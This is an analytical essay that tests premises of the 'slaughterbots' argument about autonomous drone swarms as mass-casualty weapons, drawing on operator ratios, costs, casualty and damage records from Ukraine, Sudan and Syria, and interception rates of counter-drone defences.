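Ukrainian cargo drones instead automate the flight up to its final minutes. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes a system in which the operator marks an area on a map, software plans the routes and flies the whole group there, and the operator then takes manual control. One of the first battalions to make regular use of the system doubled its deliveries within a month. Between them, the two systems automate the flight from launch to arrival, which leaves the choice of target as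 the main job for a person.

Most developers say they want to keep a person in that job. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, describe an operator who supervises several drones, confirms the target and decides whether to attack. They help develop the software of Swarmer, the Ukrainian company whose drones fly in threes, and they say it has "supported" more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, which could mean anything from planning a route to dividing up an attack. The American military wants more autonomy. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* (2026) quotes a call for swarms that complete a mission end to end with "minimal operator intervention", though still under "meaningful human command".

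Some weapons already choose their own targets. Russia's V2U appears to be one. In the podcast, Russell gave the example of the Israeli Harpy, which can patrol an area for up to six hours and dive on anything that fits a description, such as the radar signal of an air-defence system. In September 2026, *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reported that a Swedish drone had chosen a target and hit it, but had relied on a map that a person had drawn. That person presumably set the limits of the search.

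Premise 1 is therefore true of only a few of the weapons in use. How far off the danger is depends on why the rest still have pilots.

### An attacker who doesn't care whom the drones hit

Choussat thinks the pilots are there because choosing targets on a battlefield is difficult. The enemy uses camouflage and decoys. Friendly troops may be close by, and an armoured vehicle is worth attacking only at its weak points. For now, people handle these problems better than software does.

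All of these difficulties come from having to avoid the wrong target or defeat a hard one. Someone who wants to kill civilians and doesn't care which ones has neither problem. Choussat argues that indiscriminate mass killing needs much less autonomy than ordinary combat. If he is right, the slow progress of autonomy at the front is weak evidence of how close the technology is to being usable in a massacre.

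The reasoning seems sound as far as the choice of target goes. Kallenborn doubts that software can tell a farmer from a fighter, but that matters only if the attacker wants to tell them apart.

The thesis is weaker on the rest of the attack, because the drones would also have to find their way around a city. Choussat's evidence is that drones have been able to explore buildings and locate people since at least 2022, but these typically cost tens of thousands of dollars. He expects a military version costing thousands of dollars to be possible "in a matter of years", if it isn't already. His forecast is loose, as he leaves open whether cheap swarms of thousands of drones will be universally available in 5, 10 or 15 years.

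Choussat also grants that most countries have no motive to build such a weapon, since discrimination is useful in war. This creates some tension with premise 3, because the factories that mass-produce small drones make them for armies, which mostly want weapons that discriminate. Choussat answers that falling costs may tempt states to use indiscriminate drones as a deterrent or to give them to terrorist proxies. Russia's continued use of the V2U despite civilian casualties suggests that at least one army will tolerate a weapon that discriminates badly, but not necessarily that it wants one that doesn't discriminate at all.

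The thesis doesn't extend to the selective killing that Russell and Aguirre fear most. A drone that hunts members of one ethnic group, or people on a list, has to recognise them, which takes more capable software than attacking indiscriminately.

### How many drones one person controls

Armies are pursuing autonomy for much the same reason that Russell fears it, which is that weapons need fewer people to operate them. *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) describes Ukraine building autonomy into its drones and ground robots because it is short of soldiers. Kallenborn's article for the Modern War Institute mentions staff shortages and burnout among US Air Force drone operators. In *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion*, Hosford (2026) expects AI to let the Chinese military fly more drones with the same number of people or fewer.

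In combat, each person still controls a small number of drones, but tests have reached much higher numbers. The best documented test is the last field experiment of OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. It brought together more than 300 air and ground robots, all based on commercial models, according to DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021). Two contractors each had a single operator in charge of its share of the robots, according to the Potomac Officers Club, a club for government contractors. The Chinese figures are more recent but come from state television. Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026), in *PLA Watch*, cite a broadcast about a test at a military university, and Hosford cites a claim by the state-owned electronics company CETC.

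The American military held its first swarm demonstration with live explosives in the United States in January 2026. The swarm was tiny by comparison. DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026) describes one drone leading three others towards a column of inflatable tanks. An official wouldn't specify whether AI was involved. The Pentagon asked entrants in the trials planned for that June to fly at least four drones at a time.

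| Who | Drones for one person | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian units with Swarmer software | Usually 3, up to 8 | Combat |
| Lasar's Group, Ukraine, 2026 | 5 | Bombing raids |
| US troops in Florida, 2026 | 4 | Live explosives, inflatable targets |
| CETC, China, 2026 | 96 | Company's claim |
| Raytheon, OFFSET, 2021 | 130, plus 30 simulated | Field experiment |
| Northrop Grumman, OFFSET, 2021 | 174, in the air and on the ground | Field experiment, mainly scouting and patrol |
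| National University of Defense Technology, China, 2026 | More than 200 | Test shown on state television |

One person can evidently supervise a couple of hundred machines when the task is observation. Northrop Grumman's operator did so for three and a half hours. In combat, one person supervises only a handful of drones, for several reasons that include enemy interference and the time needed to approve each target. A small attack drone usually flies for about fifteen minutes, according to Choussat. If an operator needed thirty seconds to check and approve a target, they could approve thirty attacks in that time, even with three thousand drones in the air.

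If a human must check each attack, killing more people therefore takes more operators, which autonomy is supposed to make unnecessary. Premise 2 requires weapons that attack without that check. Kallenborn similarly told Russell that people can't manage huge numbers of drones, so the key limit on a swarm's size has been how much the drones can do alone.

CETC, a developer of drone swarms, argued in a September 2026 article that people are too easily impressed by the sight of "hundreds of drones flying together" (summarised in Liang 2026, *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*). The company considers coordinating large groups of identical aircraft a solved problem in China. It says work remains on tactics against an opponent who adapts, recognising small targets in cluttered surroundings, and getting different kinds of drone to cooperate. CETC sells swarms, so its account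 of their shortcomings is probably more reliable than its claims about what they can do.

Russell thought the engineering was more achievable. In 2021 he knew of no demonstration of ten thousand drones acting as a unit, but thought a well-funded crash programme with the right scientists could deploy such a swarm in less than two years. Nearly six years later, nobody has shown one in public, and the largest swarms for which there is decent evidence have hundreds of drones. His estimate could still be right, because he was describing what a determined state could do, and no state is known to have tried.

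The record-setting drone light shows over Chinese cities are weak evidence for premise 2, because the drones follow preset paths over a site the designers know, don't have to find anything, and have nobody trying to stop them.

The Modern War Institute article does not discuss the difference between flying a preset path and searching for targets. After listing Intel's drone displays, Kallenborn writes that if someone gave all 2,018 drones bombs, they "certainly could inflict mass casualties". But show drones fly to points in the sky that their designers chose in advance. Someone could instead preset paths to places on the ground, as Russian crews do with the Shahed. That would be dangerous, but it would be a bombardment of fixed places, and the argument from autonomy concerns weapons that search for people.

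The drones in Russell's argument don't need to cooperate, so the coordination problems on CETC's list wouldn't hinder them. But tests of coordination also provide little evidence of how well thousands of drones could find their own targets.

### Production and prices

Ordinary small drones easily satisfy premise 3. Ukraine's defence ministry said in March 2025 that it planned to buy about 4.5 million first-person-view drones that year. A pilot steers this kind of drone through a camera on its nose. Choussat puts the price of a small attack drone at $500. A Shahed, which is much larger and flies much further, costs tens of thousands of dollars.

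Other countries buy far fewer drones than Ukraine. In its 2026 call for swarms, the Pentagon admitted that the United States "currently lacks the inventory and the doctrine" to deploy cheap robotic weapons in large numbers. By September it planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners of a competition, a little over 1% of what Ukraine had planned to buy in a single year (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*).

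The problem with these figures is that a $500 drone needs a pilot. Choussat estimates that a module that lets the drone follow a target after losing its connection costs about another $500. Such equipment is no longer rare. The trade magazine Defense and Munitions reports, apparently from the manufacturer, that Auterion has shipped more than 30,000 of its Skynode Strike kits to Ukraine. But even with such a module, a person must still pick the target and fly the drone most of the way. Drones that can search a building unaided cost tens of thousands of dollars.

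Ten thousand drones would cost $10 million at $1,000 each and $200 million at $20,000 each. Few groups without a government behind them could pay $200 million. Nobody has published a reliable price for a small drone that can find and attack people without human help, because no one is known to mass-produce it. Premise 3 holds for piloted drones and is a reasonable extrapolation for autonomous ones, because software costs almost nothing to copy and sensors and processors tend to get cheaper.

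The Future of Life Institute stresses that these weapons need no costly or rare raw materials, while Kallenborn writes in *Swarming Drones* that swarms "require a strong sustaining industrial base". Both can be right, because small drones are cheap only when large industries produce their motors, batteries and chips by the million. A small group would depend on that industry without owning any of it.

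In the podcast, Kallenborn expected that only states like China, Russia and the United States, and perhaps Turkey and a few other middling powers, would have forces of around a million drones working together on land, at sea and in the air. Russell replied that he was concerned about large numbers of small devices, which could spread as Kalashnikovs have. He put the number of Kalashnikovs in private hands at 75 million. The comparison supports his point that a cheap weapon can spread widely, but those rifles belong to millions of different people, and his argument depends on a few people acquiring thousands of drones.

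### Bombs and rifles scale too

Russell answers the objection that any weapon does more harm in larger numbers by arguing that other weapons also need more people to operate them as their numbers grow. This argument works well for rifles and howitzers, but two older weapons complicate it.

The first is the landmine, which Kallenborn describes in the podcast as a very simple form of autonomy because it explodes in response to a physical signal and nobody decides on each victim. Mines are cheap to make and need no operators, and a few people can lay many of them. But they usually kill only one or a few people at a time, because they can't move and someone has to come to them. Cruise missiles, by contrast, fly to their targets without a pilot, but only states can afford to fire them in quantity.

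Like a mine, an autonomous drone would work without an operator, but it would travel like a missile, perhaps at a price much closer to the mine's. That combination would be new. Russell's "logical consequence" therefore depends on mobility and a low price as well as autonomy.

Drones also need people for work other than piloting, but some of that work stays the same however many drones there are. Recognition software has to learn from thousands of images, and a drone pilot from the Irish Guards calls preparing them "a mammoth task" in the British Army's *Strength in swarms*. Once that work is done, the software can go into any number of drones. Kallenborn says the same of the algorithms that divide up tasks, but adds that a robust military capability still takes serious design, testing and verification.

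Other work grows with the number of drones, because people have to build, check, charge, move and launch each one. Russell had heard of up to 15 people for every large military drone such as the Predator, counting launch, recovery, maintenance and monitoring as well as flying. He thought drones the size of a pizza box were much more within the reach of a small organisation. That is surely right, but it is a much weaker claim than the "no support personnel" of his 2016 article. Machines can do some of this work too. At the OFFSET experiment, one company showed equipment that automatically launches, recovers and recharges up to 80 drones.

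A pilot has to work while the drone is flying, so a thousand piloted drones in the air at once need roughly a thousand pilots. The other jobs are done beforehand, many of them by factory staff and suppliers who needn't know what the drones are for. An attack can therefore depend on the labour of far more people than knowingly take part in it.

The number of people needed also depends on whether the attacker means to keep fighting. An army needs crews, repair shops and supply lines that can keep up with daily combat. Fink and Westlake also stress the intelligence work of locating each target, and checking and updating the information about it, before the drones leave. A group that planned a single attack on civilians would avoid most of this work. Russell's "few people" is believable for one attack with weapons that someone else has made and tested, but it is much too low for a group that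 had to develop and build thousands of its own, or for an army in a long war.

### "Any arbitrary threshold"

Kallenborn's boldest claim is that a swarm can pass any arbitrary threshold for mass destruction, because few limits exist on how far it can grow. A little algebra shows why this sounds stronger than it is. Let *N* be the number of drones, *a* the share that reach people, and *k* the average number of deaths each of those causes. Then

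deaths = *N* × *a* × *k*

and the attack passes a threshold *T* whenever *N* is at least *T* / (*a* × *k*). As long as *a* and *k* are above zero and stay constant, some value of *N* is always large enough. Suppose, purely for illustration, that every ten drones launched kill one person. A threshold of 1,000 deaths would take ten thousand drones, and a threshold of 100,000 would take a million.

The same algebra works for howitzers and kitchen knives, so the claim proves too much. It also assumes that *a* and *k* stay constant as the attack grows, which is almost certainly false. Deaths per drone could fall because people take shelter once an attack has begun and several drones may go after the same victim. They could also rise, because defenders may run out of ways to stop the drones. Kallenborn acknowledges in the same article that the harm is "highly context dependent", which is hard to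 reconcile with the word "any".

He doesn't hold to the claim literally elsewhere, writing that swarms are unlikely to do as much harm as the Tsar Bomba, the largest hydrogen bomb ever tested, or most other major nuclear weapons. The summary of a talk by Kallenborn, in *Swarms of Mass Destruction*, compares swarms to chemical weapons, biological weapons that don't spread from person to person, and possibly low-yield nuclear weapons. A threshold at the level of a large nuclear bomb would be as arbitrary as any other, and by his own account a swarm would be unlikely to pass it. His claim is much more modest and far more plausible at the thresholds he names, which are one or two thousand casualties, including injured people.

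The argument is stronger when the number of attackers is held fixed. Five people can't do a hundred times more harm by buying a hundred times more rifles, but they might by buying a hundred times more drones that need no pilots, within the limits of their money, their suppliers and the defences they meet.

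## What drone attacks have killed and destroyed so far

The number of drones needed to kill a thousand people depends on the deaths per drone launched (*a* × *k* in the notation above). Past attacks give a rough idea of this figure, but it varies enormously. In the mass bombardments of Ukraine, roughly one person has died for every hundred drones. In Sudan, a few explosions in a crowded market may have killed more than 150 people.

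### The Syrian case

Early writers on swarms had little evidence besides the January 2018 attack on Russian bases in Syria, and sources disagree even about the number of drones. Kallenborn gives 13 in his study for the Air Force but ten in his Modern War Institute article. Russia's defence ministry reported that ten flew at the Khmeimim air base and three at the naval base in Tartus, so the lower figure probably leaves out Tartus. A figure of 31 also circulates, possibly because someone swapped the digits of 13.

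The damage is equally uncertain. Russia said it had stopped every drone. A group called the Free Alawite Movement said the attack had destroyed a $400 million S-400 air-defence launcher, though that sounds more like the price of a whole battery with its radars and several launchers. Kallenborn points out that both sides had strong reasons to exaggerate or lie. The attack shows that rebels could send a group of drones at a defended base, but nobody is known to have died, so it doesn't show how lethal such a group might be.

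### Strikes on crowds

The deadliest drone attacks have hit people gathered in one place. On 5 October 2023, drones carrying explosives struck a graduation ceremony attended by cadets' families at the military academy in Homs, Syria. The Syrian health ministry counted 89 dead, including 31 women and five children, and 277 injured. The Syrian Observatory for Human Rights, a monitoring group based in Britain, put the death toll above 120. No one claimed responsibility for the attack, and the number of drones is unknown.

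Since then the worst attacks have been in Sudan, where the army has been fighting a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), since April 2023. In September 2025 a drone hit a mosque in El Fasher during dawn prayers and killed more than 70 people, according to local rescuers, who blamed the RSF. On 4 December drones struck a kindergarten in Kalogi and then the hospital that was treating the victims. The World Health Organization counted 114 dead, 63 of them children.

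Drones killed more than 1,630 civilians in Sudan between January and October 2026, about 73% of the civilian deaths the UN human rights office confirmed there (Bernacchi, 2026, *Drone Strikes Killed More Than 1,630 Civilians in Sudan*). The office thinks the real number is higher. These deaths came from many separate strikes. One of the larger ones hit a market and hospital in Al-Muglad on 4 March and killed at least 50 civilians (JURIST, *Drone strikes civilians in Sudan, prompting UN concern*).

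Two attacks on markets in October 2026 may have killed more than a hundred people each. The first, on 19 October, hit Amiet market in Abyei, a region that Sudan and South Sudan both claim. Estimates of the deaths range from 30 to 226:

- Local officials first reported 73 deaths and then 153, according to allAfrica's *'Many Still Missing' As Abyei Market Drone Strike Toll Rises* (2026).
- The region's information minister later gave a total of 226, made up of 153 people buried in one mass grave and 73 in another, according to Ynet's *At least 226 reported killed in Sudan drone strike on crowded market* (2026). Since 73 was also the first day's toll, this total may count some people twice.
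- The Rio Times' *Sudan Official Asks UN to Probe Abyei Attack* (2026) gives a figure of more than 80.
- The UN's peacekeeping chief told the Security Council on 5 November that at least 30 people had died and about 59 were injured, according to allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026). Peacekeepers were still checking whether 30 was too low.

A witness told Reuters of five powerful explosions, after which a fuel store inside the market caught fire. He saw 28 burned bodies in one spot. The average was about 30 deaths per explosion if the toll of 153 is right, or six if the UN's figure is. The fire probably killed many of the victims, so the toll is weak evidence of what the same weapons would do elsewhere. A senior Sudanese officer admitted to the Associated Press that the army had carried out a drone strike in the area, but said it targeted fuel tankers supplying the RSF and that the dead were RSF members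 or smugglers.

A week later a drone strike hit a market in Nyala, a city under RSF control. The rights group Emergency Lawyers blamed the army and reported more than 100 dead and 113 injured (Nibramich, 2026, *Sudan drone strike on market kills more than 100, rights group says*). The medical charity Doctors Without Borders received 36 bodies at its hospital and treated about 150 injured people. The two figures for the dead don't necessarily conflict, since families may have buried many of the dead without taking them to a hospital. Some of the dead were reportedly RSF members (allAfrica).

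The number of drones used in most of these attacks is unknown, and may not be very informative. Both sides in Sudan have large drones that drop bombs or fire missiles and then fly home, so a single aircraft can cause several explosions and attack again the next day. These drones resemble conventional bombers more than the small, disposable drones in *Slaughterbots*.

### Bombardments by hundreds of drones

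Russia and Ukraine launch far more drones at each other than the forces in Sudan do, but each attack kills far fewer people than the worst strikes there. Russia launched 948 drones and 34 missiles in 24 hours on 23 and 24 March 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine (2026). The attack killed at least six people and injured around 50, according to BreakingNews.ie. In May, Russia launched more than 1,560 drones over two days, which L'Orient Today (2026) called the largest two-day air attack of the war.

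A deadlier attack came on 14 October. President Zelensky said Russia had used 850 Shahed-type drones since nine that morning, and officials counted at least 17 dead and 67 injured across Ukraine (Heins, 2026, *Russian attacks kill at least 17, injure 67 across Ukraine*). On the November night when Moscow said it had shot down a record 1,336 Ukrainian drones, Russia launched only 158. One person died and ten were injured in Dnipro, according to ABC News.

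These three attacks and the September 2025 weekend bombardment involved about 2,750 munitions, nearly all drones, and killed at least 28 people. That is about one death per hundred drones, with a range from one in 50 to one in 200. The rate for drones alone is probably lower, because missiles and perhaps other weapons caused some of the deaths. But some of the drones were decoys, and excluding them would raise the rate.

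Air defences explain much, but not all, of the low toll. In the March attack and on the November night, about 70 drones in total got past the defences, and at least seven people died. Even if a different drone killed each of those seven, about nine in ten of the drones that got through killed nobody, so we can't assume one death for every drone that reaches a city. This is to be expected, because many drones are aimed at power stations and other infrastructure, and people in Ukrainian cities get warnings and have shelters.

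The Ukrainian attacks on Russia look similar, although the figures are Russian and unverified. In August 2026 Russia reported destroying 822 drones in one night. At least six people died, according to Associated Press' *Ukraine launches one of its largest aerial attacks of the war* (2026). In the November attack, regional officials reported nine injuries and no deaths. Six of them were hurt when debris fell on a house in the Krasnodar region, so a drone can injure people even after defences stop it.

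### Short-range drones

Small drones near the front line are a better test of the premise that a drone can kill a person it reaches, because their pilots often aim at individual people and vehicles. UN human rights monitors in Ukraine count the civilians these drones kill and injure.

| Period | Killed | Injured | Share of casualties who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 to April 2025 | 395 | 2,635 | 13% |
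| May 2026 | 64 | 539 | 11% |
| July 2026 | 111 | 710 | 14% |
| October 2026 | 68 | 380 | 15% |

The first row comes from UN News' *Short-range drone attacks deepen crisis on Ukrainian frontlines* (2025). The monthly figures come from United Nations in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026), Frontliner's *The drone sees its target* (2026) and h.ua's *У жовтні 2026 року російські атаки забрали життя щонайменше 372 цивільних* (2026). July was the worst month the monitors had recorded up to that point.

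Most of the civilians hit by these drones survived, but about one in eight died. Premise 4 therefore holds as worded, because a small drone can kill. The share who die has barely changed since the early years of the war, while the number of deaths has risen from about ten a month to 111 in July 2026. This suggests that short-range drones are killing more civilians because there are more attacks, not because each attack has become deadlier.

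Larger weapons killed a greater share of the people they hurt. In October 2026, Russian glide bombs killed 92 civilians and injured 331, so about 22% of the casualties died. For all weapons together, the share was about 16%, with 372 civilians killed and 1,981 injured that month, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026).

The monitors don't know how many drones missed or never arrived, so their figures can't give a number of deaths per drone launched.

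### The "80% of casualties" figure

Writers often say that drones cause 70% or 80% of the casualties in Ukraine. Choussat uses 80% without naming a source. An early version of the claim appeared in the New York Times in March 2025. Roman Kostenko, a senior member of the Ukrainian parliament's defence committee, told the paper that drones caused about 70% of casualties on both sides, and commanders said the share reached 80% in some battles. The 80% figure therefore seems to have begun as an estimate for particular battles and later been applied to the whole war.

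In January 2026 Zelensky said that drones accounted for more than 80% of the enemy targets Ukraine destroyed, but those targets include vehicles and positions as well as soldiers. None of these figures comes from a published count of dead and wounded soldiers. They are estimates by one side in the war, though they are plausible because people on the ground broadly agree that drones have overtaken artillery.

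Even if the 80% figure is right, it doesn't measure how deadly each drone is. Ukraine claims to have killed or wounded roughly 400,000 Russian soldiers in 2025. If drones caused 80% of those casualties, that would be one soldier killed or wounded for every 14 of the 4.5 million small drones Ukraine planned to buy that year. This estimate is very rough, because Ukraine may not have received or used all the drones that year, it has an interest in overstating Russian losses, other kinds of drone caused some of the casualties, and many of the small ones were aimed at vehicles. Still, it suggests that a thousand small drones would cause far fewer than a thousand deaths, even with a trained pilot for each.

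### Property damage

Drone attacks have set records more for damage than for deaths. The damage matters under the California and New York AI laws because their thresholds include damage of more than $1 billion, as well as deaths and serious injuries.

On 14 September 2019, drones and cruise missiles hit the Saudi oil facilities at Abqaiq and Khurais. The Houthi movement in Yemen claimed the attack and said it had used ten drones. Saudi Arabia counted 18 drones and seven missiles and blamed Iran, which denied it. No deaths were reported. The attack cut Saudi output by 5.7 million barrels a day, about half the country's production and 5% of the world's.

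That is hard to turn into a single damage figure. At about $60 a barrel, the lost output was worth some $340 million a day, so three days at that level would come to more than $1 billion. But Saudi Arabia restored part of the output within days and sold oil from storage in the meantime, and much of the oil it didn't pump could still be pumped later. Repairing the plant was a separate cost, and the jump in world oil prices hurt buyers but benefited other producers.

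Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases with drones on 1 June 2025. Its security service said the drones hit 41 aircraft and did $7 billion in damage, while American officials estimated that they hit up to 20 and destroyed about ten. Russia admitted that some aircraft had caught fire, but one of its deputy foreign ministers said the planes were damaged, not destroyed, and would be repaired.

The Ukrainian figures work out to about $170 million per aircraft. At that average, ten destroyed aircraft would still be worth $1.7 billion, though the average depends on Ukraine's valuation. The strike therefore probably did over $1 billion in damage with 117 small drones, and Russia reported no casualties. Zelensky said each drone had its own operator, so the attack required at least 117 people.

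Ukraine has also burned billions of dollars' worth of goods in the warehouses of the online retailer Wildberries, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That total covers a series of attacks, and nobody has shown that any single attack destroyed more than $1 billion worth.

### The attacks side by side

| Attack | Drones | Who or what guided them | Deaths | Injured | Main damage | Who counted |
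|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian bases, Syria, January 2018 | 10, 13 or 31 | Preset routes | None reported | None reported | None, or one missile launcher | Russia; Free Alawite Movement |
| Abqaiq and Khurais, September 2019 | 18, plus 7 missiles (Houthis: 10 drones) | Probably preset routes | None reported | None reported | Half of Saudi oil output for a short time | Saudi Arabia; Houthis |
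| Homs, October 2023 | Unknown | Unknown | 89 to more than 120 | 277 | Not the main harm | Health ministry; Syrian Observatory |
| Bomber bases, June 2025 | 117 | Pilots, with software as a backup | None reported | None reported | About 10 aircraft destroyed, or 41 hit | US officials; Ukraine |
| El Fasher mosque, September 2025 | Probably one | Probably a pilot | More than 70 | Unclear | Mosque | Local rescuers |
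| Kalogi, December 2025 | Unknown | Probably pilots | 114 | 35 | Kindergarten and hospital | World Health Organization |
| Ukraine, 23–24 March 2026 | 948, plus 34 missiles | Mostly preset routes | At least 6 | About 50 | Many sites | Ukrainian authorities |
| Russia, 16 August 2026 | At least 822 | Probably mostly preset routes | At least 6 | Unclear | Many sites | Russian authorities |
| Ukraine, 14–15 October 2026 | 850 | Mostly preset routes | At least 17 | 67 | Many sites | Ukrainian authorities |
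| Amiet market, 19 October 2026 | Unknown; five explosions | Probably pilots | 30 to 226 | About 59 | Market and fuel store | UN; local officials |
| Nyala market, 26 October 2026 | Unknown | Probably pilots | 36 to more than 100 | 113 to 150 | Market | Doctors Without Borders; Emergency Lawyers |
| Russia, 15–16 November 2026 | At least 1,336 | Probably mostly preset routes | None reported | 9 | Fires at four industrial sites in Azov | Russian authorities |

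The attacks that used the most drones did not kill the most people. Every attack in the table that killed more than 50 people struck a gathering. Those in Sudan probably used one or a few fairly large bombs or missiles each. But a large warhead isn't enough by itself to kill that many people. Hundreds of Shaheds, which carry bigger warheads than any small drone, have killed fewer people in a day than one strike on a mosque.

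No documented attack has sent hundreds of small drones after individual people at once, the scenario in *Slaughterbots*. The closest parallel is the daily use of short-range drones along the Ukrainian front, but those attacks are spread over hundreds of kilometres and many months.

### Autonomous attacks on civilians

There is no well-documented case of a fully autonomous swarm attacking civilians. People chose the targets in most of the attacks above, by piloting the drones or setting their routes beforehand. Homs is the main exception, because nobody has publicly established how the attackers guided those drones.

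Two cases come closer to an attack by an autonomous swarm. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces in Libya had attacked retreating fighters in 2020 with the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that could strike without a link to its operator. The panel didn't say whether the drone was choosing its own targets at the time, or whether it killed anyone. Russia's V2U drone is a stronger candidate, but it is unclear how many civilians it has killed or injured, or whether the drones were working together when they did.

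A fully autonomous attack could also have happened without anyone outside the attacking force knowing. Kallenborn notes that full autonomy is very hard to verify because it exists mainly in code. Wreckage may show that a drone had no radio link, but victims of an ordinary-looking drone can't tell whether a person or a program chose them as targets.

Without a clear case, extrapolating from past attacks is risky. At the bombardment rate of one death per hundred drones, ten thousand drones would kill about a hundred people. That rate is probably too low for an attack meant to kill people, because Russia and Ukraine send many of their long-range drones at infrastructure. At the rate of one casualty per 14 drones bought, ten thousand drones would kill or wound about 700 people. That rate comes from pilots attacking soldiers, who wear armour, spread out and live in dugouts. Civilians caught by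 surprise would be much easier to hit.

By contrast, multiplying the market strikes' thirty deaths per explosion by ten thousand drones would overestimate a swarm's death toll, because few places are as crowded as a market, people scatter after the first explosion, and most targets have no fuel store beside them.

All these rates also come from attacks in which people chose the targets or the routes. An autonomous drone would have to find its own victims, and nobody has published data on how often one succeeds in a city. To kill several thousand people, ten thousand drones would have to cause at least one death for every few launched, and no documented attack by hundreds of drones has come close to that rate. Such a toll might still be possible, but predicting it requires assumptions about a new kind of attack that past attacks do very little to support.

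## Defences, and who could mount a mass attack

The death toll from an attack by ten thousand drones would depend partly on the defences they met, and such an attack is a concern only if someone who wanted a massacre could launch that many. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, doubted the makers of the film *Slaughterbots* on both counts in *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (IEEE Spectrum, 2017), published within six weeks of the film's release. Scharre is a former US Army Ranger who led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. He called the film effective propaganda but a failure as an argument for a ban.

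Scharre accepted that engineers could build the drones. He objected to four other assumptions that he found in the film, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes in full:

1. Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones to use as weapons of mass destruction.
2. No effective defences against the drones exist.
3. Governments can't keep military-grade weapons out of terrorists' hands.
4. Terrorists can launch large, coordinated attacks.

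In his view, these ranged from questionable at best to "completely fanciful".

Stuart Russell and three colleagues associated with the Future of Life Institute, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark, published a point-by-point reply early in 2018. Russell also responded to the first and third points in Breaking Defense's *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones* (2019), saying that without a ban, companies could legally mass-produce the weapons, which would become about as easy to obtain as assault rifles. He had earlier told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that he knew of no effective defences. Russell (2022) argues that autonomy makes very little coordination necessary.

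Scharre wrote that nothing can keep crude autonomous drones away from terrorists, because the technology is already too common. Russell likewise conceded to Breaking Defense that no spy agency could catch everyone who makes a few, and said the barrier was mass production. The two sides still disagree about whether such weapons will ever exist in huge numbers, who would get them, and how much defenders would do to counter them.

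Scharre ended the exchange in IEEE Spectrum's *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018) by writing that people who agree on what is technically feasible can still disagree about what will happen. He thought such disagreements have as much to do with politics and institutions as with engineering. Nearly nine years of events now bear on all four assumptions.

### Kinds of defence

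Scharre called the film's portrayal of helplessness a "farce" and said something as simple as chicken wire could defeat its drones. In a study for the US Air Force, Kallenborn cites a count of 537 anti-drone systems on the market, but says their effectiveness is still uncertain.

**Jamming** drowns out the radio signals a drone depends on, such as those from its pilot or from navigation satellites. It has worked well against simple drones. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Moving Targets*, the Islamic State's small drones in Iraq caused alarm and delayed operations, but American jamming largely countered them and they did little serious damage.

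**Guns and interceptors** destroy drones in the air. Ukraine uses fighter aircraft, surface-to-air missiles, crews with guns on trucks, and small interceptor drones that fly at the attacking ones. The interceptor drones matter most against mass attacks, because a defender can't afford to fire an expensive missile at every cheap drone.

**Microwave and laser weapons** use energy instead of ammunition. A laser burns one drone at a time, while a microwave beam can disrupt the electronics of many at once. In April 2025, Britain's Ministry of Defence announced that a microwave weapon had defeated two swarms in one engagement during an army trial. The American company Epirus said its microwave weapon stopped all 61 drones flown at it in Indiana that August, 49 of them with a single pulse. The ministry and Epirus chose to publish these results, and the operators in both trials knew the drones were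 coming.

**Nets** and other barriers keep drones away from people. Ukraine has hung netting over many roads near the front, so Scharre's suggestion of chicken wire is more serious than it sounds. But a net protects only the place it covers, and people eventually have to leave. Short-range drones were still killing Ukrainian civilians in record numbers in July 2026, long after Ukraine began putting up nets.

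Autonomy weakens jamming much more than it weakens the other defences. A drone that finds its own way and its own target has no link to a pilot for a defender to cut. Weaver made this point in *'Slaughterbots' and Other (Anticipated) Autonomous Weapons Problems* (2017), two weeks after the film came out. Weaver is a computer security researcher who also runs a company that develops cheap autonomous drones. Kallenborn quotes a US National Academies report that found even consumer drones can increasingly fly without a radio link.

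A swarm in the strict sense still has one kind of link that can be jammed, because its members must communicate with one another. Kallenborn therefore counts communication as a weakness of swarms as well as a strength. The drones in Russell's argument don't need this link, because each can search alone. Bullets, nets and microwaves work whether a person or a computer is steering the drones.

This is a problem for Scharre's position because jamming is the cheapest way to protect a large area and has the longest record against terrorists' drones. But it doesn't justify the film's claim that no defence works.

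### Interception rates in Ukraine

Ukraine's air defences have fought more drones than anyone else's. Its armed forces publish the share of Russian drones they shoot down or jam.

| Period | Type of drone | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | All types | 80% |
| March 2026 | All types | 90% |
| September 2026 | Jet-powered | About 55% |
| 22–28 November 2026 | Jet-powered | 77% |
| 22–28 November 2026 | All others | 91% |
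| Early December 2026 | Jet-powered | 80% |
| Early December 2026 | Ordinary Shaheds | 95% to 100% |

The first two figures come from *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* (Kossov, 2026). The November figures come from *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026). The rest come from *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026), which reports on a press conference by Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi.

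Changes in the interception rate over the year are more informative than any single rate. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that Ukraine began using interceptor drones on a large scale in the spring. By May, they had destroyed more than 3,500 drones, and Russia launched noticeably fewer in the following months. Russia then turned to jet-powered drones, which are faster and harder to catch. It launched about 350 in June, 1,500 in July and 2,730 in September, and almost half of the September drones got through. By December, Ukraine was again stopping four in five.

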